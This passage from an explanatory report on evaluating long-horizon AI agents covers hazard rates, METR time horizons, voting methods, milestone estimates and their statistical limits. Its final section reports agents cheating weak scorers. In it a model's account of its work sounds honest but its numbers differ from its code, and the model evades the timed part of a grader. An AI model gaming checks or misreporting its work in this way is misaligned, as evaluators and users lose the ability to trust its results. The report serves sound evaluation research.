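Tests cannot measure this sum, because it depends on steps beyond those the evaluator has watched. Imagine two agents whose hazard rate is $1/(i+1)^2$ for the first 10,000 steps. After that, one agent's rate keeps falling, while the other's stays at about one in 100 million. The second agent is certain to fail eventually, but half of the runs that survive the first 10,000 steps will last another 69 million.

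### Errors the agent can undo

So far, every error has been fatal, but agents can undo many of their mistakes and try again. If each attempt at a step succeeds with probability $a$, goes fatally wrong with probability $b$ and otherwise changes nothing, as in the earlier example of repairing a file, the agent completes the step with probability

$$\frac{a}{a+b}$$

An agent that gets half its attempts right and makes a fatal error once in a million attempts completes 1,000 steps 99.8% of the time, compared with 37% for an agent that gets 99.9% of steps right but can't recover from an error. If no error is fatal and each attempt succeeds with the same probability $a$, the agent eventually finishes every step, as the fairness assumption in planning requires, taking an average of $1/a$ attempts per step.

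A fatal error is one that the agent does not notice or cannot undo. An evaluator who wants to predict performance on long tasks should therefore count fatal errors separately from other errors. Fatal errors may be so rare that a short test contains none.

### Half-lives

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the constant hazard rate to METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering. Ord measured length by the time a human needs, and assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that time. Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The length at which it succeeds 80% of the time should be

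$$\frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5}\approx 0.32$$

times the half-life. For 99% success the factor is about 1/69, and for 99.9% about 1/693. METR had estimated 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

Humans did not fit the pattern. They succeeded at about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant hazard rate predicts a success rate below 1% on 12-hour tasks, but theirs was still above 20%. This may be because humans are better at correcting earlier mistakes, but Ord also warned that a mixture of people or tasks with different hazard rates could produce the same effect.

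In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with Weibull curves, on which the chance of success at length $t$ is

$$S(t)=e^{-(t/s)^k}$$

Here $s$ sets the scale, and $k$ determines whether the hazard rate falls ($k<1$), stays constant ($k=1$) or rises ($k>1$). The estimates of $k$ were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. On tasks ten times its half-life, an agent with $k=0.6$ succeeds about 6% of the time, compared with 0.1% for an agent with the same half-life and a constant hazard rate. It does worse on tasks shorter than its half-life, and the task length at which it succeeds 99% of the time is about 1/1,160 of the half-life instead of 1/69. Its success rate still tends to zero as tasks get longer, because $(t/s)^k$, the total hazard up to length $t$, grows without limit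 for every positive $k$.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that one cannot tell from such curves whether the hazard rate falls during a task. Suppose the hazard rate is constant within every task, but half of the tasks are hard, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 100 minutes. At a length of 100 minutes, the agent completes almost none of the hard tasks and half of the easy ones, or 25% overall. At 200 minutes it completes 12.5%. If all tasks shared one constant hazard rate, it would complete 25% squared, or about 6%, so the rate appears to fall even though it is constant in each task. Zhao proves that the curves METR fits are always compatible with a rate that rises during each task.

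Evaluators can estimate $k$ from repeated runs of the same task. If an agent completes a task with probability $q$, two independent runs both succeed with probability $q^2$, the same as one run of a task with twice the total hazard. When the hazard rate is constant, that task is twice as long. In the example, two runs at 100 minutes both succeed in 12.5% of cases, which matches the success rate of one run at 200 minutes. More generally, the matching length is $2^{1/k}$ times the original, so $k$ can be estimated by plotting success rate against task length for single runs and for pairs of runs, then comparing the two curves.

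Zhao did this with two releases of METR's data, the earlier covering 33 models and the later 20, and found no evidence that hazard rates fall during a task. For the five leading models in the earlier release, runs from different batches pointed to a rising rate. In the later release, three of the five leading models that Zhao could check this way showed a rising rate. But none of the ten leading models clearly did when Zhao used only tasks whose human times METR had measured rather than estimated.

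These results assume that runs are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. To interpret $k$ as a change during a run, Zhao also has to assume that the first hour of a ten-hour task is like a one-hour task. METR's data cannot be used to test this assumption, because each task has only one length. Long tasks might instead be harder from the start.

### The same task with more steps

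Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem with a task they could make as long as they wanted. They gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model needed no plan and no outside knowledge, so any error was an error of execution.

All but the two smallest models tested over a growing number of turns were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would not have reached that point until turn 69. Larger models lasted longer, even though the smaller ones could already do each step.

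To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns. Even with a fully correct record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, apparently because the text had grown long. It fell further as they put more wrong answers into the record. Very large models were almost perfect at turn 100 with a correct record, but they too became less accurate after seeing errors presented as their own. Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering did not lose accuracy in this way, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

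When errors are repairable, seeing past errors can lower an agent's chance of succeeding on its next attempt. It cannot affect the chance of a flawless run, which contains no errors to see. An evaluator who tests single steps only from a clean start will miss the effect of past errors, so they should also start some tests from records in which the agent has already failed several times.

In another experiment, models had to add up many numbers in a single turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the steps were independent and equally reliable, GPT-5 would make one error in about 9,800 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet one in about 1,900. Sinha and colleagues stress that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, because real agents choose among many actions and may have several correct plans.

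Other experiments also show departures from a constant rate, in both directions. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine older models on four artificial tasks. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a constant rate fitted better than a straight line or a sudden collapse. But accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. In one task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain of links by inspecting each one in turn. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with two or four links and 87% of the time with eight. A constant rate would give 76% with 16 links, but the model succeeded only 13% of the time. GPT-4o-mini fell from 20% with eight links to 7% with 16, slightly better than the predicted 4%.

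Mittal also found that models got worse faster when they could see only a shortened record of their work, but Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier turns helped models that were copying their own errors. The effect of shortening the record presumably depends on whether the agent still needs what was removed.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) compares ten models over 23,392 runs. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. At a constant failure rate, it would have completed 33% of tasks four times as long, but it completed only 22%. Averaged over all ten models, though, success fell from 76% on short tasks to 51% on long ones and was about the same on very long ones. A survey, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), reasonably treats independent errors as a useful but unconfirmed starting assumption. It describes evidence that failures cluster at particular stages of a run, so runs tend to go either well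 or badly wrong.

### A million moves without an error

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1=1{,}048{,}575$ moves. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, make every move correctly.

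They gave every move to a fresh copy of the model. It received the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. Because it never saw a long record, it could not be misled by one. For each move, the software collected answers until one answer had $k$ more votes than any other. If each answer is right with probability $p$, and all wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), the right one wins with probability

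$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

With $p=0.99$, raising the required lead by one vote makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely. For the 20-disk puzzle, the chance of a flawless solution is 34% with a lead of three and 99% with a lead of four.

This is why the total number of answers grows only slightly faster than the number of moves $n$. If a task is 99 times longer, each decision has to be about 99 times more reliable, which raises the required lead by one vote. The required lead therefore grows in proportion to $\ln n$, and the total number of answers in proportion to $n\ln n$.

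Any fixed lead still fails on long enough tasks, because it leaves a small, constant chance of error at each step. A lead of four is enough for 20 disks, but with 30 disks, which take about a billion moves, only about one run in 70,000 would be flawless. With a lead of six, about 99.9% of runs would be flawless.

Meyerson and colleagues kept the lead fixed during the run, but their formula also applies if the lead grows. Suppose the software requires a lead at move $i$ large enough to keep the chance of a wrong decision below $1/(100i^2)$. With $p=0.99$, that is a lead of eight at the millionth move and 11 at the billionth. Over any number of moves, these chances add up to less than 0.017, so the chance of never making a wrong decision stays above 98%. Under these assumptions, a finite measurement of accuracy on single moves would support a certificate for tasks of any length.

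The assumptions are demanding. Each answer must be right at least 99% of the time at every move, including moves in puzzles larger than any tested. Meyerson and colleagues found that error rates hardly changed as they added disks, which is encouraging, but they tested only a limited range of sizes. The errors must also be independent. If the model gives the same wrong answer most of the time at even one position, adding votes makes that answer more likely to win.

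In two runs on 10,000 sample moves, the model never got the same move wrong twice. In the full puzzle, however, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would be if errors were independent. The software therefore discarded very long or badly formatted answers, which tended to go with confused reasoning, and this removed many of the shared errors. One move still needed 18 rounds of voting. The software accepted an answer once it led by three votes, which gives a 95% chance of a perfect solution if the model errs less than about once in 270 answers.

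One success in one attempt, however long the run, shows by itself only that the system solves the 20-disk puzzle at least 5% of the time, with 95% confidence. Any stronger claim relies on the measured error rates and the assumption of independence.

The method also needs a correct way to split the task. For this puzzle, the prompt contained a strategy that determines every move, and the next copy needed to know only the disks' position and the previous move. Program repair has no such strategy, and several different edits may be equally good, so identical answers may be rare. Splitting the task into larger pieces makes voting much less efficient. If $p=0.99$ and each answer covers 500 steps, fewer than 1% of answers are completely right. This may help explain why Sinha and colleagues gained little from majority voting on answers that covered many steps. Meyerson and colleagues have tried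 letting models find the split themselves, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers.

### Running a business for a year

Some long tasks have no sequence of correct moves. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had agents run a simulated vending machine. Each part of the work was simple, but performance often deteriorated over long runs. Vending-Bench 2, released later in 2025, covers a simulated year, and in a related version several agents each run a machine and compete with one another. *AutoVend* (2026) lists newer simulations of a supermarket, an online shop and up to four online stores that share a warehouse.

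These tests usually score an agent by how much money it makes, so the formula $p^n$ does not apply directly. A bad order may cost little and be easy to make up for, or it may tie up cash the agent needs months later. As *AutoVend* points out, a final result reveals little about why an agent succeeded or failed, so some evaluators now also measure intermediate progress and trace gains and losses to particular actions. An agent that has done well for a simulated year has shown that it can cope with the delayed effects of its decisions within that year. A second year would start with the stock, debts and records left from the first.

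### Multiplying milestones

Evaluators can also split a task into a few large stages instead of many small steps. In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues used this approach to estimate whether models could do dangerous tasks at which they almost never succeed. They divided each task into milestones, started the model several times from a prepared state at the beginning of each, and combined the results into an estimate for the whole task. If $M_i$ means that the model reaches milestone $i$, the basic formula is

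$$P(\text{success})=P(M_1)\,P(M_2\mid M_1)\cdots P(M_n\mid M_{n-1})$$

Testing each milestone separately takes far fewer runs when success is rare. If a model passes each of four milestones 10% of the time, it completes the whole task on average once in 10,000 runs. Measuring that rate with complete runs would take tens of thousands of them, but a few dozen attempts at each milestone give a rough estimate.

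Testing milestones separately saves no work when failure is rare. The chance that an agent passes every milestone $n$ times out of $n$ is the product of the milestone success rates, raised to the power $n$. This is also the chance of $n$ flawless runs of the whole task. Certifying 99% success therefore takes 299 passes at every milestone, which is as much work as 299 complete runs.

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, checked the method on ten tasks that models could sometimes complete. They compared 100 full runs of each task with 100 attempts at each milestone. When they counted a run as a success only if the model had passed every milestone in order, the true success rate was outside the estimated range for just one task. When they counted every run that reached the right final answer, the true rate was outside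 the range for seven tasks, and the estimates were consistently too low, because the models had found other routes to the answer. The formula is correct only if every successful run passes through the same milestones in the same order.

Phuong and colleagues used a second method for tasks in which the model got stuck. A human expert looked through the model's possible next actions, ranked by how likely the model was to take them, and picked the first that seemed useful. If the expert picked the action in position $i$, the researchers multiplied the estimated chance of success by $1/(i(i+1))$. This factor is at most one half, even if nearly every possible action would have been fine. Ten easy steps would therefore reduce the estimate to one in 1,024. Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates were much too low and had little relation to the true success rates.

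Estimates that are too low are dangerous when the question is whether a model could do harm. More recent work asks for an upper limit and takes account of repeated attempts. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, show how much depends on what a failure erases. If each failure sends the agent back to the start, it has to pass all the milestones in a row. If it keeps its progress, it only has to pass each of them at some point. With a small chance $p$ of passing each of $k$ milestones, the chance of completing the task within $B$ attempts is roughly

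$$Bp^k\quad\text{or}\quad\frac{(Bp)^k}{k!}$$

respectively, as long as these numbers are small.

They applied their method to one of Phuong and colleagues' tasks, in which a model had failed ten times out of ten at each of four milestones. They asked how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The limit was 185 attempts if every failure sent the agent back to the start, but 10 if it kept its progress.

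Even these limits assume that there is no other route and that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone than it was in the test, whatever has happened before. Suppose instead that in one deployment out of ten the agent finds an approach that always works. Single attempts at each of two milestones would succeed 10% of the time, which suggests a 1% chance of passing both in two attempts, but the true chance is 10% because the same approach passes both.

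UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, draws a more cautious conclusion from testing models on the component tasks needed to copy themselves to other computers. It argues that a model that cannot do every task probably cannot replicate on its own, but it does not claim that a model that can do them all can replicate.

An evaluator who wants to show that an agent can do a task need not worry about alternative routes, which can only help the agent. But a stage that starts from a prepared state, such as a person's tidy work, may be easier than one that starts from the agent's own work. An agent might reliably repair the second module of a program when an expert has repaired the first, but fail when it builds on its own clumsy repair. Højmark and colleagues dealt with this by starting each milestone from states that the model had reached on its own. This works only for milestones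 whose starting points the agent has already reached in a test.

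## Measured time horizons and how far they can be extended

Evaluators can also run agents on whole tasks of many lengths and measure how the success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The best-known measurements of this kind are the time horizons published by METR, a research nonprofit.

### From human times to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and security to complete each task as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agent. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. METR says an ordinary average would make the lengths about 25% greater. For the 29% of current tasks without usable human times, METR relies on an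 expert's estimate.

Next, METR runs the agent on each task, typically six times, and scores each run as a success or a failure. It then fits a curve that gives the chance of success $p$ at a task of human length $t$:

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of $t$. At $t=h$ the chance of success is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls around that point, and the 80% horizon is $h(1/4)^{1/\beta}$. Tasks from a large family of similar tasks get less weight in the fit.

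For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's results give an $h$ of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, so $\beta$ is about 0.6. The same curve predicts 20% success on 120-hour tasks. It also predicts 99% success only on tasks shorter than 20 seconds, which is hard to take literally. The curve has only two parameters, so results on short tasks affect its predictions for long ones, and vice versa.

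### What the number leaves out

The hours in a 12-hour horizon measure how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work unaided. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and an agent might also keep running for days without finishing anything.

METR counts a task as long only if the work is connected. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its example of a typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems, much like the repair example used here. But METR's suite contains only particular tasks of this kind, none longer than 30 hours.

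The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR applied the same method to other kinds of work, it found fairly similar horizons in mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. On some benchmarks, task length may not be a useful measure. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although expensive jobs presumably take longer.

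Even within software, METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. An employee who has worked on a codebase for years would finish many similar tasks faster than METR's contractors, who see the code for the first time. METR therefore compares a two-hour horizon to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer.

### The top of the range

METR's estimates become much less precise as agents approach the longest tasks in the suite.

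| Agent | Suite | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | January 2026 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | January 2026 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | about 12 h | 5 h to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview | January 2026 | 16 h or more | outside the reliable range |

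In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. This narrowed the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 considerably. However, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and had estimated the lengths of the rest.

The improvement did not last long. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.6, 66 hours, is more than twice the length of any task in the suite, so it comes entirely from extending the curve. To find the task length at which an agent fails half the time, an evaluator needs both shorter and longer tasks, and METR had few longer ones for the strongest agents. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete. When METR added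 Claude Mythos Preview in May, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

The choice of tasks also affects the trend. Kwa and colleagues had found that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old suite and 131 days on the new one. Moving to the new suite lowered METR's horizon estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. These differences affect forecasts. An agent's horizon would grow from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours in about 22 months if it doubled every 196 days, METR's figure for the whole period, or in 15 months if it doubled every 131 days.

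### Choices in the analysis

In March 2026, METR examined how much its estimates depend on the way it fits the curve. It had just corrected a mistake that made the curves too shallow, and the correction lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

In one experiment, METR replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes and fitted the curve again. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered data described a better agent. The logistic curve assigns almost no probability to failure on a very easy task, so even a few such failures flatten the whole fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% later. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, which also almost doubled the 80% horizon.

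METR also tried other curves, including some that assume no particular formula. For Claude Opus 4.6, the reasonable ones differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. Excluding publicly available tasks lowered the 50% horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. A few AI research tasks caused almost all of this drop, including one that Claude Opus 4.6 always completed but Claude Opus 4.5 never had. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop just shows how much a handful of tasks can change the estimate.

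The human times are also uncertain. METR calculates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. METR is more likely to have overestimated the lengths of the tasks with the longest recorded times, so an agent that completes them appears to have a longer horizon than it does.

To estimate the effect of random error in the times, METR added more of it, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to times with no error. This lowered the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 38 minutes. Using other curves or only the private tasks gave adjusted estimates between about five and eight hours. METR puts little weight on the exact numbers because adding as much error as the data probably already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

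Correcting for failed human attempts has the opposite effect. If someone gives up on a task after six hours, the task probably takes longer than six hours, but METR averages only the successful attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. The two corrections could roughly offset each other for Claude Opus 4.6, though nobody has estimated them together.

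ErnestScribbler also found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3, but multiplying every horizon by the same number does not affect the time between doublings. An error that grows with task length would distort the doubling time. For instance, if METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals, the long tasks would look shorter than they are and the measured growth would be too slow. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

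### When ten times longer is hardly harder

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models.

They used item-response theory, which exam designers use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of students from the same set of answers. In their main model, an agent $j$ has an ability $\alpha_j$, a task $i$ has a difficulty $\theta_i$, and the chance $p$ that the agent completes the task satisfies

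$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha_j-\beta\theta_i$$

The difficulty depends on the human time $T_i$:

$$\theta_i=f(\log_2 T_i)+\xi+\varepsilon_i$$

Here $\xi$ is an effect shared by all tasks in a family, and $\varepsilon_i$ is an effect specific to task $i$. The function $f$ converts human time into difficulty for AI. It need not be a straight line, but longer tasks can never be easier on average. If $f$ were a straight line and there were no other effects, this would be METR's curve with the same steepness for every agent.

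The fitted $f$ is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than three-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from three to 30 minutes therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart.

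Nguyen and Fithian tested their statistical model by predicting results on families of tasks left out of the fit. Their model did better than a version of METR's curve on all 12 of their measures, but most of the gain came from older AI models with horizons of two to 15 minutes. For the strongest AI models, the two curves almost coincide, so the new method does not make their estimated horizons much more certain.

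They also looked at repeated runs. If the runs were independent and METR's curve gave the right chance of success for each task, an agent's runs on a task would all have the same result about 60% of the time, but in the data they did 83% of the time. Much of the difference must come from tasks that are easier or harder for AI than their length suggests. Nguyen and Fithian's model allows for this correlation between runs on the same task.

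After rescaling, the abilities $\alpha_j$ match METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizon estimates do. METR's numbers may therefore be a good ranking of general ability on its suite, but in units that correspond only loosely to human hours, contrary to the usual reading of its chart.

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI capability has equal units, unlike the Celsius scale, where each degree is the same amount of warming. Lewis argues that without equal units, nobody can tell whether AI is improving exponentially. The flat stretch supports this objection, since ten times the horizon can mean a small or a large gain in ability. Still, the claim that the longest task an agent completes half the time has doubled in length can be true and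 useful even if some doublings are easier than others.

For longer tasks, Nguyen and Fithian warn that $f$ need not continue in a straight line. If week-long tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than day-long ones, a small gain in ability could extend an agent's horizon from a day to a week. If difficulty instead rises steeply with task length over some range, horizons could stall while ability keeps growing. Fitting a straight line would not reveal either pattern, and we cannot tell which one to expect from results on tasks of up to 30 hours.

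### Records from real work

METR rejects the inference from its chart that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, though people who share the chart often imply this, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

Some AI companies now publish records of how often agents complete real research tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses these records to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do. Agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Horizons projected from benchmark scores were 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

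The difference is too large to dismiss, but part of it comes from how the figures are compared. Naam's benchmark figures are projections from a general index of AI capability. The longest 80% horizon Naam reports from METR's own chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times the OpenAI figure rather than 33 times. The units also differ. Naam acknowledges that an expert who already knows the field may finish a task up to ten times faster than METR's contractors, so a task that takes 16 minutes inside OpenAI could count as two hours or more on METR's scale.

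OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October 2026, the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we place each rate at the logarithmic midpoint of its time range and draw METR's type of curve through the two points for each month, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes. This is a doubling every five months, similar to METR's trend. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 to 16 minutes.

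This calculation is rough because it uses only two points, and the 80% figures extrapolate well beyond them. But it suggests how METR and Naam could both be right. Agents inside OpenAI may be improving about as fast as METR's chart implies at tasks they complete half the time, while the length of task that someone can delegate with little risk of failure hardly grows. METR says that a 50% horizon does not mean people can delegate all shorter tasks, because some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

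OpenAI's records also show that task length alone explains little about whether agents succeed. Its agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring model training, 35% at launching it, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. A single time horizon for "AI research" averages over all these kinds of task.

METR's main defense of its chart is that the growth rate matters more than any one horizon. One of the original paper's main authors wrote in January 2026 that they had no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Task lengths in the suite vary by a factor of roughly 10,000, so errors of this size have little effect on a trend over several years. This defends the trend well, but it doesn't help someone certifying a particular agent.

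### Adding longer tasks

METR released an updated time horizon chart in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that abilities relevant to AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America (2026), in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, reports that the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others with less clear standards of success. Some capabilities continue to grow exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that requires judgment.

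Longer tasks make it possible to measure longer time horizons, but calibrating them takes a lot of work. Suppose METR wanted four people to attempt each of 300 one-month tasks, the number of tasks it would need in each range of lengths for a 99% horizon. That would take about 200,000 hours of skilled work, or 100 years of full-time employment. Asking experts to estimate how long the tasks take requires far less work, but their estimates for the existing tasks were often wrong by a factor of two or more.

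An evaluator may also use a few demanding tasks instead of estimating a horizon. For its September 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, METR had ten working days of access and tested the model on five tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Passing five out of five randomly chosen tasks would show, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is at least 55%. A task like the training competition can provide more information than a pass or a failure because it measures how well the agent did, but it does not directly show how success changes with task length.

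### An infinite horizon

In a January 2026 explanation, METR mentions what it considers a good argument that a fully general AI would have an infinite time horizon. One way to spell it out is that people complete long projects by dividing the work into parts, keeping records, and noticing and correcting mistakes. If an agent could do all of this at least as well as people, it could complete at least half of the tasks of any given length that people can complete. Its success rate would never fall below 50%, so it would have no finite time horizon.

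The argument depends on the strong assumption that the agent succeeds at least 50% of the time on tasks of every length. Matching the people in METR's tests would not be enough, because their own 50% horizon was only about an hour and a half. To meet that requirement, the agent's hazard rates can add up to no more than about 0.69 over an endless run. Even a constant risk of one fatal error in a million steps is too high, because the total keeps growing with the length of the run.

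If some future agent does have an infinite horizon, growth at a constant rate cannot lead to it, because doubling a finite number any number of times gives another finite number. The doublings would have to speed up, unless the horizon jumped all at once. Suppose that the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. All the infinitely many doublings then fit into

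$$4+4(0.9)+4(0.9)^2+\dots=\frac{4}{0.1}=40\text{ months}$$

If each doubling takes only 5% less time than the one before, the total is 80 months. METR notes that the AI Futures Project's forecasts are similarly sensitive, since changing one assumption about this speed-up can move the predicted arrival of the first AI able to automate coding from 2028 to 2050.

METR compared an exponential trend with a hyperbolic one, which becomes infinite at a finite date, and found that the exponential fitted much better for models released up to March 2025. This is evidence against a rapid speed-up before then, but it doesn't rule out one that starts later.

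Fitting METR's curve to an individual agent's results also cannot show whether that agent's time horizon is finite. For any positive $\beta$ and finite $h$, the predicted success rate falls to zero as tasks get longer, so the formula gives every agent a finite horizon, even one that would complete most tasks of every length. The Weibull curves do the same. Methods that assume no formula avoid this, but they make no prediction beyond the longest task in the data.

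To see how much the formula matters, compare two imaginary agents, with $t$ in hours:

$$p_1(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/120)^{0.6}}\qquad p_2(t)=\frac12+\frac{1/2}{1+(t/18.8)^{0.74}}$$

The first agent has a horizon of 120 hours. The second succeeds more than half the time at every task length, so its horizon is infinite. But on tasks of up to 30 hours, their success rates differ by at most about one percentage point.

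| Task length | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95% | 95% |
| 8 hours | 84% | 83% |
| 30 hours | 70% | 71% |
| 120 hours | 50% | 60% |
| 1,000 hours | 22% | 53% |

An evaluator would need about 8,000 independent 30-hour tasks for the difference between these agents to reach twice the standard error. If the tasks took 1,000 hours each, about ten would be enough.

But even the long tasks would support only a claim about the lengths tested. Tests with a time limit could refute an infinite horizon but not verify one, as with other claims about every task.

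Beyond some length, tasks also have no human completion times to compare against. Nobody can time an expert working alone on a 100-year task, and people usually work together even on projects that take months. A METR author asked whether an agent with a three-year horizon would have to replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or do the whole job independently. The author acknowledged that this question had no right answer, because METR's tasks at the time involved no back-and-forth with people.

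## Whether a test result reflects the ability

An agent can pass a task without doing it properly, or fail a task it is able to do. The failure rates and time horizons above don't account for either possibility. False passes matter most to people who want to rely on an agent, and false failures to people who want to be sure it can't do something dangerous.

### Passing without doing the task

Automatic scorers usually check only part of what people want. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of problems from real open-source programs, counts a repair as successful if the program then passes its tests. According to METR's *Notes*, a series of short research updates, the people who maintain those programs would reject roughly half of the passing repairs by recent agents. If an agent passes 80 tasks out of 100, perhaps only 40 of its repairs are good enough to use. Some of the other passing repairs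 might become acceptable after feedback from the maintainers, but the benchmark score doesn't show how many. METR also found that agents do substantially worse when scored holistically, on the whole product, than when scored by an algorithm.

Agents also exploit weak scorers. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* says METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks, often in elaborate ways that METR thinks people would not consider. False passes on hard tasks especially distort a time horizon because it depends on very few long tasks. METR therefore searches its runs for cheating, using language models, keywords and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and correct the scores. This process misses cheating that nobody finds suspicious.

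Cheating can be hard to spot even for someone who is looking for it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), peralice describes running Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 on a benchmark of honeypots, tasks with a deliberate opportunity to cheat. It cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. At first, peralice thought some of Fable's cheating cases were grading errors, because the model's account of its work sounded honest, but the numbers in that account differed from the ones in its code. On an ordinary programming task with a flawed scorer, the model did much of the work outside the part of the program that the scorer timed. From a few days of tentative experiments, peralice suspects that Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and is only better at avoiding recognizable honeypots.

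### Tasks that need judgment

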